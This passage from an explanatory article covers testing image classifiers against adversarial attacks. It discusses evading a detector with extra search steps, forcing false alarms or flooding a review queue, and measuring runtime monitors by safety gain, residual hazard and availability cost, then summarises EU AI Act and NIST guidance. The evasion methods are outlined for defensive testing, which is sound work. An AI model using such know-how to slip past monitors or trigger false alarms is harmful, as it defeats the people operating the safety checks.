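Testers can also adapt existing attacks. In one test, Vashagh and Razavi-Far generated altered images with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, then used 80 more search steps to make them evade the detector. A tester could use those extra steps to search for images that evade both the detector and the second check.

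The number of test images limits what the tester can conclude. If none of n flagged attacks passes the check, the true pass rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that the check passes fewer than 3% of flagged attacks, the limit in an earlier example, the tester needs about 100 flagged attacks, none of which passes. At a detection rate of 38.8%, that takes about 260 successful attacks on the classifier. The result applies only to attacks of the kind tested, so a better search for attacks could still get a higher share past the check.

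### Testing against people who want alarms

An attacker who wants to trigger alarms has an easier job, because he doesn't have to fool the classifier or keep his changes small. To simulate this attacker, the tester should start with images that the system labels correctly and try to make it withhold the label. The tester could push the score above the higher threshold, make the check fail, or keep the check busy until the time limit expires. The tests should include both crude methods, such as a large patterned sticker, and subtle ones.

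For each method, the tester should record the share of images on which it works and the smallest change it needs. For attacks on the review queue, it is more useful to measure how many images one sender must submit before honest users have to use the fallback. The test should also include attackers who send from many accounts.

After the system rejects the image, the tester should try to get past the fallback too, because an intruder may want to reach it. A drill can test the other people involved. The operator sends a harmless test alert through the real system, cancels it, and asks everyone who received the alert whether they also saw the cancellation.

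The operator should repeat these tests whenever the classifier, the detector, the check or a threshold changes. A new classifier may be more accurate on its own but share more of its mistakes with the existing check.

### Measuring safety and availability together

Engineers call a component that watches a model in use and raises an alert when its output looks unsafe a runtime monitor. A detector with a rejection rule is one example. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures:

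- Safety gain is the improvement in safety from using the monitor.
- Residual hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place.
- Availability cost is the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

The general versions compare what happens to the whole system with the monitor, without it, and with a model that makes no mistakes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use a simpler version that treats each image separately:

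safety gain = wrong outputs rejected / all images

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted / all images

availability cost = right outputs rejected / all images

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. If attacks are the only errors at the gate, rejecting every flagged image gives a safety gain of 39 per million images, a residual hazard of 61 and an availability cost of about 50,000. With the second check and an adapted attacker, the figures are 4, 96 and about 5,000. The measures therefore depend on which attacker the tester assumes. They are averages over a set of images, whereas the total robust loss counts the worst an attacker can do to each image.

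Dario and colleagues tested three monitors for a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the program is meant for. The second flags images with unusual brightness, colour or detail. The third flags an output if the program's internal values fall outside the ranges seen during correct detections. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, and the program got about 20% of the images wrong. The last column below is an added calculation of the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

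| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal values | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

The three monitors together cut the residual hazard almost in half, but rejected about three correct outputs for every wrong one. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. Only the monitor of internal values did much better than random rejection, catching nearly twice as many errors. The position monitor has a separate justification, since a pilot shouldn't rely on the program outside the conditions it was designed for, even when its output is correct.

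A residual hazard of zero can also be misleading. When Dario and colleagues blurred the pictures moderately, the appearance monitor reduced the residual hazard from 0.421 to zero at an availability cost of 0.579. The original hazard and the availability cost add up to one, so the monitor had rejected every picture, which may be the right response to a badly blurred camera. The tests used natural or accidental disturbances such as fog and noise, so they don't show how the monitors would perform against an attacker.

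Random rejection is a useful baseline for any detector. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, included it when they tested monitors for a program that detects cars, and found two trained monitors no better than the random one at improving safety. In a test that counted only misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car, their own monitor had a safety gain of zero, so it caught none of these misses. Salvi and colleagues still take its availability cost of only 0.03 in that test as evidence that it can protect the car without interrupting it much.

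### When good scores hide a bad response

Measures for individual images can miss what happens after a rejection. Guerin and colleagues showed this in a driving simulator, where an emergency system had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. They added a monitor that stopped the car when the picture lost contrast or objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels.

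| What the test measures | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in individual images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors on individual images and rarely interfered, but over whole runs it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time spent driving by 80%. The difference comes mainly from the fallback, which stopped the car at the first alert and kept it stopped for the rest of the run, so a single false alarm ended the drive. If false alarms hit 6.5% of frames independently, the average car would get about 15 frames into a run of 220 before stopping. A car that could drive on after a second check would lose less time.

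Rejection can also make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues describe a drone that looks for a clear place to land in an emergency, with a monitor that rejects doubtful sites. If the monitor rejects every site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor identified about 80% of the unsafe sites, but a comparison of where the drone would have landed with and without it showed a safety gain of only 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212. The gain for an individual image could be negative, because the monitor sometimes rejected a good site when the alternative was worse.

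*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how to find such problems by replaying the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The tester can then count the accidents the monitor prevented and the interventions that weren't needed. At the gate, this would mean staging the same arrivals twice and recording who gets in and how long everyone waits, including those sent to the fallback.

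### Requirements in the EU and guidance in the United States

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to include, "where appropriate", "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". These attacks include adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A detector with no planned response would therefore provide only some of the listed measures.

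The same article allows developers to make a system robust through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This describes the fallback fairly well. In the instructions for use, developers must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. But the article sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false alarm rate, and leaves open whether a system should reject a flagged input or check it again. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the Act gives little indication of what counts as appropriate.

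These requirements don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates, which take into account an amendment signed in July 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I

The office gate may fall outside the first group, because "remote" identification usually means identifying people without their active involvement, and employees walk up to the camera on purpose. An operator would need legal advice on this.

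The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market on those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Commission must also publish guidance, with a template, by 2 September 2027 on how developers should monitor their systems after sale. This could affect what developers log about flags and false alarms. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components, which could include a runway detector.

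In the United States, the main reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from NIST, the standards institute. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance on identifying, addressing and managing the risks of adversarial attacks. The report defines common terms and classifies attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues intend it as a basis for other standards and future practice guides.

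A third-party summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST)*, lists attackers' objectives as availability, integrity and privacy. The first two match the tests above, since forced alarms make a system less available and accepted wrong labels make its output less reliable. An operator can plan which attacks to run using these categories and the report's distinctions between attackers with full, partial and no knowledge of the model. Using the report doesn't guarantee that the resulting system is safe. SecurityWeek reported that NIST warned in an earlier edition that there was no foolproof method of protection.
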